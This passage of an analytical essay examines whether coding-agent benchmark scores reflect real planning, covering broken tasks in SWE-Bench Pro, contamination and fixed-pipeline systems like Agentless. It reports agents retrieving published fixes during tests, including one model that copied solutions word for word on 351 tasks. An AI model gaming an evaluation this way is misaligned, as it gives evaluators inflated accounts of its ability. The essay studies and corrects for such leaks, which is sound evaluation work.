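Part of this rise comes from how the tests were run. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6 per cent under the launch limits and 42.7 per cent without the cost limit, a gain of 25 points. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, now allows 250 turns per task, but its top score is only 61.5 per cent, although many of the newest models are missing from it. OpenAI doesn't name the model that scored 80.3 per cent or describe its settings, so the 57-point rise can't all count as progress in the models.

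After the rapid rise, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI settled on about 30 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the tasks that the filter passed.

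Three of the four kinds of defect make tasks harder than they should be: tests that accept only one implementation, prompts that omit something the tests require, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, makes tasks easier because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this fourth defect as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1 per cent.

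OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro five months after making it. It now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It argues that developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, and that it is difficult to adapt those tests to judge other solutions fairly. The same weakness had already appeared in SWE-bench and Verified. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35 per cent of Pro for strict tests, against 23 per cent of Verified, despite the requirements added to Pro.

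A model could score 80.3 per cent with 30 per cent of the tasks broken because not all of the broken tasks are impossible. Some are too easy, and a strong model can pass some of the others by guessing. Models may also have been finding the answers rather than solving the tasks.

### Finding the answer during the test

Published fixes can leak to an agent through the internet or the repository's version history. The history leak appeared first in SWE-bench and later in Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports altering the official Pro environment so that agents couldn't read the fix in the version history. Other developers may not have done the same, so two published Pro scores may come from environments with different leaks.

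An agent that searches for the answer may well be planning, since it has a goal and chooses steps toward it, even though it never traces the bug to its cause.

Retrieval is easier to deal with than memory because the trajectory shows what the agent opened and which commands it ran. Testers can use that record to count cases of retrieval and then block the source, but they can't do the same for what a model remembers.

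While revising the public set for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI found that an unnamed frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, where the projects keep their code, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

The model therefore lost 114 passes, or 15.6 percentage points on 731 tasks. A few of the 114 might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub, since agents' results vary between runs. The other 237 passes show that the model often copied when it could have solved the task without GitHub, though some of those passes may have come from memory.

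A separate team repaired the benchmark as SWE-Bench Pro Verified and seems to have found a larger effect. According to Dan and colleagues, this team blocked websites that host code, hid test files and revised 102 tasks. With the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If those 15 roughly indicate chance variation, the leaks account for about 170 passes, which would be 23 points on the full public set.

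These corrections apply only to the models the teams measured. When Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 with an open network, it contacted code-hosting sites in just 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those runs. We therefore can't subtract 15 or 23 points from every old Pro score, and nobody has reported how much retrieval contributed to the 80.3 score.

### A repaired benchmark that models almost finish

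Dan and colleagues closed these leaks in V2. During a run, the agent can connect only to its own model, and the repository's history no longer includes the fix. They also changed the grading so that V2 applies the agent's patch to a clean copy and runs the tests there. The original grader ran in the environment the agent had just used, so changes outside the patch could affect the result.

They also reviewed every task. They repaired 391, discarded 89 and left the other 251 unchanged except for improvements to the shared grading code. The new set has 642 tasks.

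The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66 per cent of the original set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from grading problems, such as a grader that ran a whole repository's tests and ran out of memory. Excluding tasks whose main problem was the grader or the environment, and a few miscellaneous edits, leaves 212 tasks, or 29 per cent of the original set. This is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams sorted the defects differently.

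If the developers' fix added something that a hidden test checks, the engineers required the instruction to mention it without explaining how to write it. They did not alter tests to suit an instruction, and they usually discarded a task when its tests were the problem. To check a new instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix wrote a solution from that instruction alone. Dan and colleagues kept the new instruction only if the solution passed the hidden tests.

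This check shows that a person with no knowledge of the fix can pass the repaired tasks, so a model can pass one without remembering anything. On the old version of some tasks, an agent that didn't remember the fix had almost no chance of passing.

One example comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The task was to list the applications on a Mac, with instructions to use an application's folder name if its proper name couldn't be read. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample` because the developers' code removes the `.app` ending. No system in the team's earlier runs passed this task, but after the engineers added the missing detail, all the leading systems did.

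A model that remembered the developers' code could have passed a task even before its instructions were repaired. Of 27 instruction repairs that Dan and colleagues examined, 18 were on tasks that every system had previously failed. This is weak evidence that the models did not remember the developers' code for those tasks, or at least did not use it. The team found many of these defects by studying failed runs, so it was more likely to miss a defect in a task that a model had passed from memory.

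The table shows results for 5 of the 11 systems, which come from Anthropic, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Google. The Hard split consists of 51 difficult tasks from the 642.

| Model | V2 (%) | Hard split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks. Every system scored above 80.3 per cent, the best public result a few months earlier, without a connection to the published answers. Flaws in the benchmark must have caused many of the strongest systems' earlier failures.

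The Hard split separates the weaker systems much better. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are about equal on the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 51 hard tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30. These tasks may not be hard in a general sense, though. Dan and colleagues selected tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and afterwards edited the instructions for 39 of them, so some may have qualified because their instructions were unclear.

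### What a closed network leaves open

All the V2 tasks come from the old public set, and their fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that closing the network stops an agent from retrieving a fix but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. V2 is therefore no better protected against memorization than the Pro tasks were in 2025, and its tasks have now been public for another year.

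Still, a score of 99.4 per cent limits how much memory could matter. Suppose Claude Opus 5 solved 15 per cent of the tasks from memory alone, the upper end of what Anthropic's own screen flagged for earlier models. By the formula used for DeepSeek's score on Verified, it must have solved 99.3 per cent of the rest. If it solved half the tasks from memory, it must have solved 98.8 per cent of the other half. If it solved nine in ten from memory, it must have solved 94 per cent of the remainder.

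So unless the model memorized nearly the whole benchmark, it can solve almost all of these tasks without recalling the complete fix. Memorization on that scale seems unlikely because OpenAI's probes found little of it on Pro, but those probes used older models. The calculation also rests on the same assumptions as before, so it doesn't account for a model that remembers a little about many tasks, such as a function's name or the general approach, and V2 doesn't control for this either.

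It also cannot distinguish general skill from familiarity with eleven well-known projects. Dan and colleagues could learn more by running the same models under the same closed conditions on the commercial set, after repairing its tasks in the same way. A large drop in scores on that set would suggest that the models depend on having seen the projects, although differences in difficulty could also cause a drop.

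The public tasks will also become harder to use as evidence. Dan and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds and released 5,778 trajectories from those tests, most of which end in a working solution. The trajectories are useful for studying how agents work, but developers can also train on them, and a later model could then have seen several complete solutions to every task in V2.

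## Do the scores hold on tasks the model cannot have seen?

A model can't have memorized a fix written after its training ended, so testers can avoid remembered answers by collecting new issues. Aleithan and colleagues collected one set in 2024, but recent models may well have trained on it. In 2025, three teams built benchmarks that keep adding issues as developers resolve them.

### Building a benchmark that stays new

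Regular updates are only practical if people don't have to prepare every task by hand. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories, then applied filters much like those for SWE-bench, again keeping only Python projects. About 153,400 pull requests remained.

The next step, getting an old version of the project to install and run for each task, usually takes the most work. A language model read the setup files in each repository and wrote installation instructions, then revised them if the installation failed. This worked for at least one task in 31 per cent of the repositories. After checking each fix against its tests, as for SWE-bench, the team had 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. They published these for both training and testing agents, and chose a much smaller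 set for the benchmark.

Automation makes it harder to keep out unfair tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the grades that OpenAI's reviewers gave when they screened SWE-bench, and used it to label each new task. On tasks held back from training, the model's labels matched the reviewers' grades 67 per cent of the time on whether the tests were fair, and 79 per cent of the time on whether the issue was clear. Giving every task the more common grade would have matched 56 per cent of the time on fairness and 80 per cent on clarity, so the labels are a poor substitute for the reviewers.

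*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which draws on more popular projects, with over 1,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks). An AI agent sets up each project by running commands and reading the errors. The installer can install only package versions that existed at the time of the issue, since newer ones often break old code.

The third benchmark, *SWE-MERA* (Adamenko, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), accepts projects with as few as 10 stars. For the first five months of 2025, the team found about 55,000 issues that each matched a single merged pull request. Only 1,600 passed the installation and test runs. A language model then graded these tasks, and the team dropped those with the lowest grades, leaving 528.

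The table shows each benchmark's size and how it deals with tasks that a model might have seen. The later figures for SWE-bench-Live come from its website, SWE-bench-Live (2025).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Planned updates | Protection against older tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 294 in the 2025 paper | 169 | Continuous | Flags a score if any issue is older than the model's release |
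| SWE-bench-Live | 1,319 at launch, 1,565 by June 2025 | 93, then 164 | Monthly | Includes only issues from 2024 onwards |
| SWE-MERA | 728 | 279 for the 528 tasks from 2025 | Quarterly | Lets users choose the period |

SWE-rebench has the strictest rule, which flags any task that dates from before a model's release. Companies often disclose little about when a model's training data ends, and later stages of training may use newer data than the official cut-off suggests. Release dates are public, and a model can't have trained on a fix that appeared after its release. However, the rule flags some tasks unnecessarily. Claude 4, for example, came out in May 2025 with a March cut-off, according to Prathifkumar and colleagues, so it had probably not seen the issues from the weeks in between.

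The starting date of SWE-bench-Live offers much less protection. The tasks in its first release are spread fairly evenly from January 2024 to April 2025, and Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among other models, on them. If that model's training cut-off was November 2024, as Prathifkumar and colleagues report, it could have seen the fixes for most of the tasks.

New tasks also don't stop an agent from looking up the fix, which is already on the web when the agent runs. The SWE-rebench team turns off web search for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A third product, Junie, has no such switch, so the team checked by hand that it had not relied on web searches beyond the task's own GitHub repository. The developers published the fix in that repository, so Junie's score should be treated with some caution.

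### Scores from early 2026

The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026), as updated in April, covers 57 tasks from 46 repositories, dated 1 February to 1 March 2026. Every model in the table below attempted each task five times, using the same simple scaffold and a 128,000-token context window. The January scores come from the same leaderboard and from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results. The Verified scores come from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, which used mini-SWE-agent. All figures are percentages.

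| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, February | Standard error between runs | SWE-rebench, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.8 | 62.3 | 0.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 65.3 | 0.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 64.4 | 1.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 75.0 | 52.5 | 1.1 | – |
| GLM-5 | 71.4 | 62.8 | 0.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 0.7 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 0.7 | 37.9 |
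| GLM-4.7 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 0.7 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.6 | 60.9 | 1.5 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2 | 57.4 | 2.8 | 43.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6 | 33.3 | 1.1 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, so some of the tasks may be slightly older than these models. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, before any of the tasks. Its score of 64.4 per cent is the best from a model that can't have trained on any of the fixes, and it shows that agents can resolve many real issues without remembering the answer.

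The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the scores because they cover only the variation between a model's five runs. With just 57 tasks, the choice of tasks matters much more. Treating the tasks as a random sample of new issues gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 78 per cent, and most of the other intervals are about as wide. Every model scored lower on the new tasks than on Verified, but they all attempted the same 57 tasks, so the drop could partly be because that month's tasks were unusually hard.

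Newer models score far higher on Verified. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2. The February results include neither model, so they don't show whether the latest gains on Verified carry over to new issues. Zhang and colleagues' older results for SWE-bench-Live cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

### The gap is not the amount of contamination

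The gap between a model's Verified and February scores is not a reliable measure of memory, because other factors can also change scores substantially. For Claude Opus 4.6, the February score is 13 points lower than the Verified score. But the six models with scores for both January and February gained between 12 and 21 points from the first month to the second, and memory can't explain a rise on newer tasks.

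Both the tasks and the rules were different. For February, SWE-rebench dropped the worked demonstrations from the prompt and removed the 80-step limit. For some tasks, it also began to supply the names of functions that the tests call, which prevents failures like those on Verified's `get_annotation` task. For five of the six models, the change in score from one month to the next was larger than the February gap with Verified.

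Run settings can matter just as much. Vals AI reports 73 per cent on Verified for GPT-5.4-mini with mini-SWE-agent, while Chen and colleagues got 46.8 per cent with the same model and scaffold. Epoch AI's scores on Verified rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. A comparison of old and new tasks therefore needs identical settings, but the runs in the table above used different ones.

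Zhang and colleagues used the same settings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live. With OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2 per cent of the tasks in Verified but only 19.25 per cent of those in SWE-bench-Live. They suggest that agents may be overfitting to SWE-bench, which would mean that developers have tuned them to its particular tasks and projects.

Larger fixes probably explain much of that gap. The average reference fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 102.6 lines across 3.3 files, whereas about 86 per cent of those in Verified touch a single file. When a SWE-bench-Live fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, the agent succeeded 48 per cent of the time, above its overall score on Verified. When the fix touched three or more files or changed over 100 lines, the rate fell below 10 per cent.

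To check for overfitting, Zhang and colleagues compared the 216 tasks from SWE-bench's own projects with the rest. The agent resolved 22.96 per cent of those 216 tasks and 18.89 per cent of the others, although the other projects were smaller and should have been easier to search. They take this as evidence of overfitting, but with this many tasks, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.19).

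The score of 22.96 per cent on the 216 tasks is 20 points below the score on Verified, but this doesn't by itself show that new issues are much harder even in familiar projects, because the two sets draw on different mixes of projects. Django supplies nearly half of Verified but none of the 216 tasks, of which 85 come from the plotting library matplotlib and 57 from pylint.

Harder tasks could also explain the SWE-rebench gap. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.6 resolves 90 per cent of the Verified tasks that would take an engineer under 15 minutes, 75 per cent of those that would take up to an hour, and 43 per cent of those that would take one to four hours. On a hypothetical benchmark with 20, 50 and 30 per cent of its tasks in these groups, the model would score about 68 per cent, even if its ability were the same and memory played no part. That drop would make up three-quarters of the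 model's 13-point gap.

### Just before and just after the cut-off

A better test compares the same model on tasks from just before and just after its cut-off, with the same scaffold and projects. Projects usually change little in a few months, so a sudden drop in score at the cut-off would suggest that the model had remembered some of the earlier fixes.

Zhang and colleagues' results by date come close to this test, though their aim was to find out whether newer issues are harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resolve rate stayed fairly stable from early 2024 to early 2025, with a slight dip in the last quarter of 2024 and a recovery in the first quarter of 2025. The model's cut-off was November 2024, so it could have seen many of the 2024 fixes but none from 2025. If memory contributed a lot to its score, the 2025 score should have been lower. The results show no sign of this, though easier tasks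 in 2025 could have hidden the effect.

Adamenko and colleagues did find a drop on newer tasks. They used the Aider scaffold and counted a task as solved if any of six attempts succeeded. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released in May 2025, solved 50 per cent of their tasks from late 2024 and 40.2 per cent of those from 2025. They write that only this model and a smaller one derived from R1 did better on the 2024 tasks than on the 2025 tasks.

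Their tables don't support that, since eight of the ten models did better on the 2024 tasks. One of the eight was Codestral, a model Mistral released in May 2024, before any of the tasks existed. Codestral can't have remembered either set, so the 2025 tasks were probably harder.

Even a perfect comparison of scores on tasks from before and after a model's training cut-off would miss most of the memory that matters for Verified. A fix from the month before the cut-off has had little time to spread, so the training data may contain one copy or none, while a Django fix from 2019 may appear in years of later releases, copies of the project and discussions. A model could therefore show no drop at its cut-off and still remember many of the old fixes.

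### Two models across the same two periods

Adding an older model to the comparison helps separate the effect of memory from changes in task difficulty. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks from two periods. The older model's training data ends before both periods, and the newer model's ends between them. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | January–June 2025 (%) | July–December 2025 (%) | Change in points |
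|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, cut-off December 2024 | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Newer model, cut-off June 2025 | 58 | 46 | −12 |

The older model had seen neither set of fixes, so its six-point drop measures how much harder the later tasks are. The newer model could have seen the first set but not the second. We subtract the older model's change from the newer model's:

−12 − (−6) = −6

Memory therefore added about six points to the newer model's score for the first period. This assumes that both models would have lost the same number of points if memory had helped neither. Without the older model for comparison, we might have attributed all 12 points to memory.

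None of the three papers makes this comparison, but two of them contain the numbers for a rough version. Badertdinov and colleagues tested two releases of DeepSeek-V3 on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. The December 2024 release can't have been trained on either set, and its score rose from 19.1 per cent on the January tasks to 21.9 per cent on the later ones. The March 2025 release could have been trained on the January tasks, and its score fell from 21.7 to 21.3 per cent. The two changes differ by 3.2 points, in the direction we would expect if the March release remembered some of the January tasks.

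This is weak evidence, because variation between runs alone gives the estimate a margin of error of nearly five points. The estimate also depends on the choice of older model. Three other models in the same table date from 2024, and their scores rose by between 0.5 and 3 points. Using each of the four as the older model gives estimates from 0.9 to 3.4 points for the March release. The paper gives release dates rather than training cut-offs, and the two DeepSeek releases may share most of their training data.

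The March release scored 4.5 points higher than the December release on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the March and April tasks. We would expect this if developers had improved the model specifically on SWE-bench, but the March release also scored 2.6 points higher on the January tasks, so some of the improvement may be general.

The SWE-MERA results show a different weakness of the method. Between the 2024 and 2025 tasks, DeepSeek-R1-0528's first-attempt score fell from 34.5 to 27.8 per cent, while Codestral's fell from 4.5 to 3.8 per cent. Subtracting one change from the other attributes six percentage points to memory, but Codestral could have lost at most 4.5. In relative terms, the scores fell by 19 and 16 per cent, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to memory. The method works best when the two models have similar scores, because comparing points and comparing percentages then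 give similar results.

It also needs many more tasks than most of these benchmarks provide. If all four scores are near 50 per cent and vary independently, a six-point effect exceeds its margin of error only with about 1,000 tasks in each period. Fewer would be enough if the two models tend to fail the same tasks, as they probably do. But one month of SWE-rebench still has far too few tasks, so testers would have to pool many months, which makes it harder to choose tasks close to a cut-off.

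### What a pass on a new task leaves open

A model can't solve an issue newer than itself by recalling the fix, but it may have seen most of the surrounding code in training. February's SWE-rebench tasks come from 46 repositories, so training heavily on one project can't raise the score much, but a model may have trained on code from many of them. Familiarity with a project still doesn't guarantee success. One of the two hardest tasks in SWE-rebench's November 2025 set came from sympy, one of the original SWE-bench projects.

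To rule out familiarity as well, testers need code that models have never seen, such as the private startup code in SWE-bench Pro.

A new issue can also repeat an old bug. Suppose a user of `tickler` reports next month that a yearly reminder set for 29 February fires on 1 March in non-leap years. Capping the day at the last day of the month fixes this, just as it fixed the monthly reminders. A model can adapt that earlier fix if it has learned it, or if it has seen the same mistake in another calendar library.

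Models now get a lot of practice with such patterns. Badertdinov and colleagues recommend their 21,336 tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting a reward when it passes. *SWE-rebench V2: Language-Agnostic SWE Task Collection at Scale* (2026) is a successor to their work. A model trained this way may have worked on hundreds of earlier bugs in the same projects that later supply the new ones. An agent that recognizes a common bug may write the repair without tracing the fault through the code.

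Badertdinov and colleagues say that SWE-rebench measures, among other things, the ability to "devise a plan". But in their tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B resolved fewer of the March and April tasks when it reasoned at length before each answer (12.2 per cent) than when this mode was off (16.6 per cent). They conclude that deliberate planning gave the Qwen3 models no measurable advantage. That conclusion may be too strong, because the scaffold prompts the model to write a short thought before every action, so it could still plan with the mode off.

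## Could a system without planning earn a clean score?

Even if an agent earned its score without remembering fixes or finding answers during the test, treating the score as evidence of planning assumes that an agent can do the work only by choosing its own steps. Repair systems that follow the same steps for every bug test this assumption, because their designers chose the steps before the system received any issues.

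### The same questions for every bug

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that prompts a language model with the same series of questions for every bug. The model answers them but never decides what to do next and can't run commands.

The program first narrows down where the bug is. It gives the model the issue text and a tree of the repository's folders and files, and the model lists the files that most likely need changing. A separate search finds code close in meaning to the issue text, and the program combines the two sets of results into a list of three files. The model sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the ones worth reading. It then reads their code and names the places to edit. For the `tickler` bug, it would pick `month_math.py` from the tree, then `roll_forward` from the headings, and finally the lines of code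 that carry the surplus days.

Because the model's answers vary, the program prompts the model four times for the places to edit. For each answer, the program gives the model the surrounding code and collects 10 patches, for a total of 40.

The program then chooses one of the patches. The model writes 40 short scripts to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests on every patch, except tests that the model predicts the fix will change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then narrows these to the patches that pass the reproduction script and submits the one the model wrote most often.

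This selection adds a lot to the score. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, submitting the most common patch resolved 77 tasks. Running the project's tests first raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction script raised it to 96. For 126 tasks, at least one of the 40 patches would have passed.

The system resolved 96 tasks, or 32 per cent, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. This was the best result of any open-source system in the comparison. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own commands, resolved 18.3 per cent with the same model, GPT-4o, and cost $2.53 per task.

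### Pipelines and agents with the same model

Fixed pipelines have improved since those results. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model specifically for this kind of work. The model writes 40 patches and 40 tests for each task, and a program runs the tests on the patches and submits the patch with the best results. This system resolved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The median for all 133 leaderboard entries up to September 2025 was 46.6 per cent, according to Martinez and Franch.

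Several models have scores on Verified both in a fixed pipeline and as agents that choose their own steps. The GPT-4o scores come from Xia and colleagues, DeepSeek's agent score from Brand and Denain, and the rest from Yang and colleagues.

| Model | Fixed pipeline (%) | Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 23.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 57.6 | 33 |
| Kimi-Dev | 60.4 | 48.6 |

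All four models did better in the pipeline, but the comparison favours the pipeline because it generates 40 patches per task, while an agent usually produces one and submits it. When Yang and colleagues limited Kimi-Dev to one patch and one test, its pipeline score fell to 48.0 per cent, almost the same as its agent score. DeepSeek's low agent score may also reflect trouble with the tools, since Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call them correctly.

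So for these models, the freedom to choose steps seems to have added little or nothing to the resolve rate. Some of the passes may come from memory. Yang and colleagues kept the Verified repositories out of the extra training data they collected, but they started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose training data may already have included the fixes. Memory would affect the pipeline and the agent alike, so it doesn't explain why the agent had no advantage.

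The comparison may come out differently for stronger models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that later systems with better models overtook Agentless, and warns against treating its early success as evidence against agents in general. In the results collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reaches 82.0 per cent with mini-SWE-agent, which leaves nearly every decision to the model. That is over 20 points above Kimi-Dev, but Opus 4.7 is a much better model. No one seems to have run a 2026 model in a pipeline like Agentless, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from letting the model make the decisions.

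Experiments with 2026 models have varied only the scaffold around an agent. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each varied by less than two points across scaffolds, while the score of Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5 points. *XFlow* (2026) added a programmed protocol to mini-SWE-agent, because an agent may not run tests even when prompted to. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on Verified from 77.4 to 79.8 per cent, so taking some choices away from the model did not lower its score.

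### Who does the planning in a pipeline?

In Agentless, the designers do the planning. Xia and colleagues decided that every repair would begin with a list of files and end with a vote among patches, and the model can't change that order. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) describes Agentless as having no autonomy, but counts it as an AI software engineer because it does the work of maintaining software.

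A defender of the planning argument can reply that the model still has to understand the code. Picking `roll_forward` from a list of headings requires some idea of how the library calculates the next reminder date, and writing the cap requires predicting what the function will return after the change. Carlsmith's definition of planning requires a model of the world, and a language model that can do both seems to have one, at least for this small piece of code.

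The model could also plan within a single answer. Kimi-Dev writes a long analysis before each patch, and Yang and colleagues found that its success rate rose during training as these analyses grew longer. The model may consider several repairs, predict the effect of each and choose the best, even though the program controls when it answers.

This reply is right that a pipeline's success doesn't prove that the model inside can't plan, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. Under premise 3 of the argument, an agent must both model the codebase and use that model to choose its steps. In Agentless, the language model models the codebase but doesn't choose the steps. A pass may therefore be good evidence that a model understands some code, but very little evidence about whether it can organize a long piece of work.

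One could also argue that Agentless as a whole plans a little. It tries 40 patches on a copy of the code and submits the one with the best results, and Carlsmith allows a planner to use any algorithm. But it plans only one move ahead, using a rule that a programmer wrote.

*SGAgent* (2026) describes a system between a pipeline and a free agent. It works in three fixed stages (locate, suggest and fix) and writes a repair strategy in the second, before any code changes. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it resolved 65.4 per cent of Verified, compared with 50.8 per cent for Agentless. The written strategy may have helped, but SGAgent also has tools for searching a graph of the code, so we can't credit the whole gain to the strategy.

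### How much is there to plan?

Fixed pipelines do well on Verified partly because most of its tasks are small. Brand and Denain set the reviewers' time estimates, which assume an engineer who knows the project, beside the number of lines changed:

| Estimated time | Share of Verified | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
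| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The first three groups together average about 13 changed lines. Most fixes stay within one file, the average fix changes 1.87 functions, and 87 per cent of the tasks are bug fixes rather than new features. Because so many of the tasks come from Django, they often share the same conventions.

The time estimates may be too low. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix four of the tasks in the quickest group, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. As Brand and Denain say, this sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, and nobody reported how well the engineers knew the projects. But even in an 84-minute fix, an engineer can spend most of the time reading and then change only two lines.

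The order of steps matters when one step limits or informs another. A fix that takes one edit in one file has no other edits to coordinate. The agent has to find the place, change it and check the result. This order suits nearly every small bug, so Xia and colleagues could write it into a program. Even the check often makes little difference. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an experiment in which prompts that added or removed test-writing changed agents' results by at most 2.6 points.

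A short fix may still take a lot of understanding. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) told GPT-5-mini where the developers had made their changes in all 500 Verified tasks and varied how much other code it saw. It generally did better when it saw related files as well as the buggy ones, and successes were most common with about six to ten relevant files. A program or another model call chose these files in advance, and GPT-5-mini wrote the patch in a single attempt, whereas an engineer who had to find the files one by one might well need a plan.

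### All the code at once

If a model can read the whole codebase in one prompt, it may not need to search. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as much of each repository as would fit. They removed comments and tests to save space and, if the code still didn't fit, left out the files that a model ranked as least relevant. They told Gemini to repeat the relevant code, reason in small steps and then write a patch. It resolved 50.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified without opening a file or running a command.

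The model did have some help, because the team collected eight patches per task and ran tests to choose among them, as Agentless does. With the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, this selection accounted for about six points of a 38 per cent score. But no part of the system explored the repository step by step, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that SWE-bench doesn't inherently require such exploration.

In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, resolved 31 of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it worked step by step in mini-SWE-agent. When they instead put every file that needed changing, along with other code, into a single 64,000-token prompt and asked for a patch in one answer, the model resolved none of the tasks.

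A second model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, resolved 7 per cent of tasks from the long prompt, but the team didn't test it working step by step, so the only direct comparison is for GPT-5-nano.

Raju and colleagues credit the agent's success to breaking the task into steps with short inputs. Its step-by-step runs averaged less than 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. They acknowledge that successful runs may be shorter because long inputs confuse the model or because harder tasks take longer.

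The drop from 31 to zero is weak evidence for planning, though it looks like strong evidence for working in steps. The agent had shorter inputs, and it could run code, see errors and try again. It could also edit files with shell commands instead of writing a patch by hand. Many of the single-answer patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. A model can make such mistakes even when it understands the bug, and an agent that sees an error message can correct them. Jiang and colleagues avoided the line-number problem by asking for the old code and its replacement, and their much stronger model succeeded on half the tasks with far longer prompts.

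The agent kept its inputs short by choosing which files to read, which is a modest form of planning. But Agentless also keeps inputs short, by showing the model a list of files, then headings, then a few functions, always in that fixed order. To isolate the value of planning, Raju and colleagues would have to compare their agent with a fixed sequence that gave the same model equally short inputs, the same feedback and the same way of editing. Without that comparison, shorter inputs, feedback and easier editing are enough to explain the gap.

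### Does a pass mean that the bug is fixed?

Every score so far counts patches that pass the tests, and a patch can pass without fixing the bug. Suppose an agent changes `tickler` to cap the day at 28 in every month. A test that moves a reminder from 31 January to 28 February would pass, but a reminder set for 31 March would next fire on 28 April instead of 30 April.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents stronger tests for Verified, written to catch such patches. GPT-5 wrote extra tests from the issue, the gold patch and the developers' own tests. It then reworked any that required a detail specific to the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traced which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 wrote tests for the lines that no test had yet run.

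In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote altered versions of the gold patch that contained subtle faults but passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each version behaved differently from the gold patch. If a faulty version passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it. If a version that behaved correctly failed, GPT-5 loosened the test it failed. This stage found many of the weak spots, but most of the effect came from the first round of extra tests.

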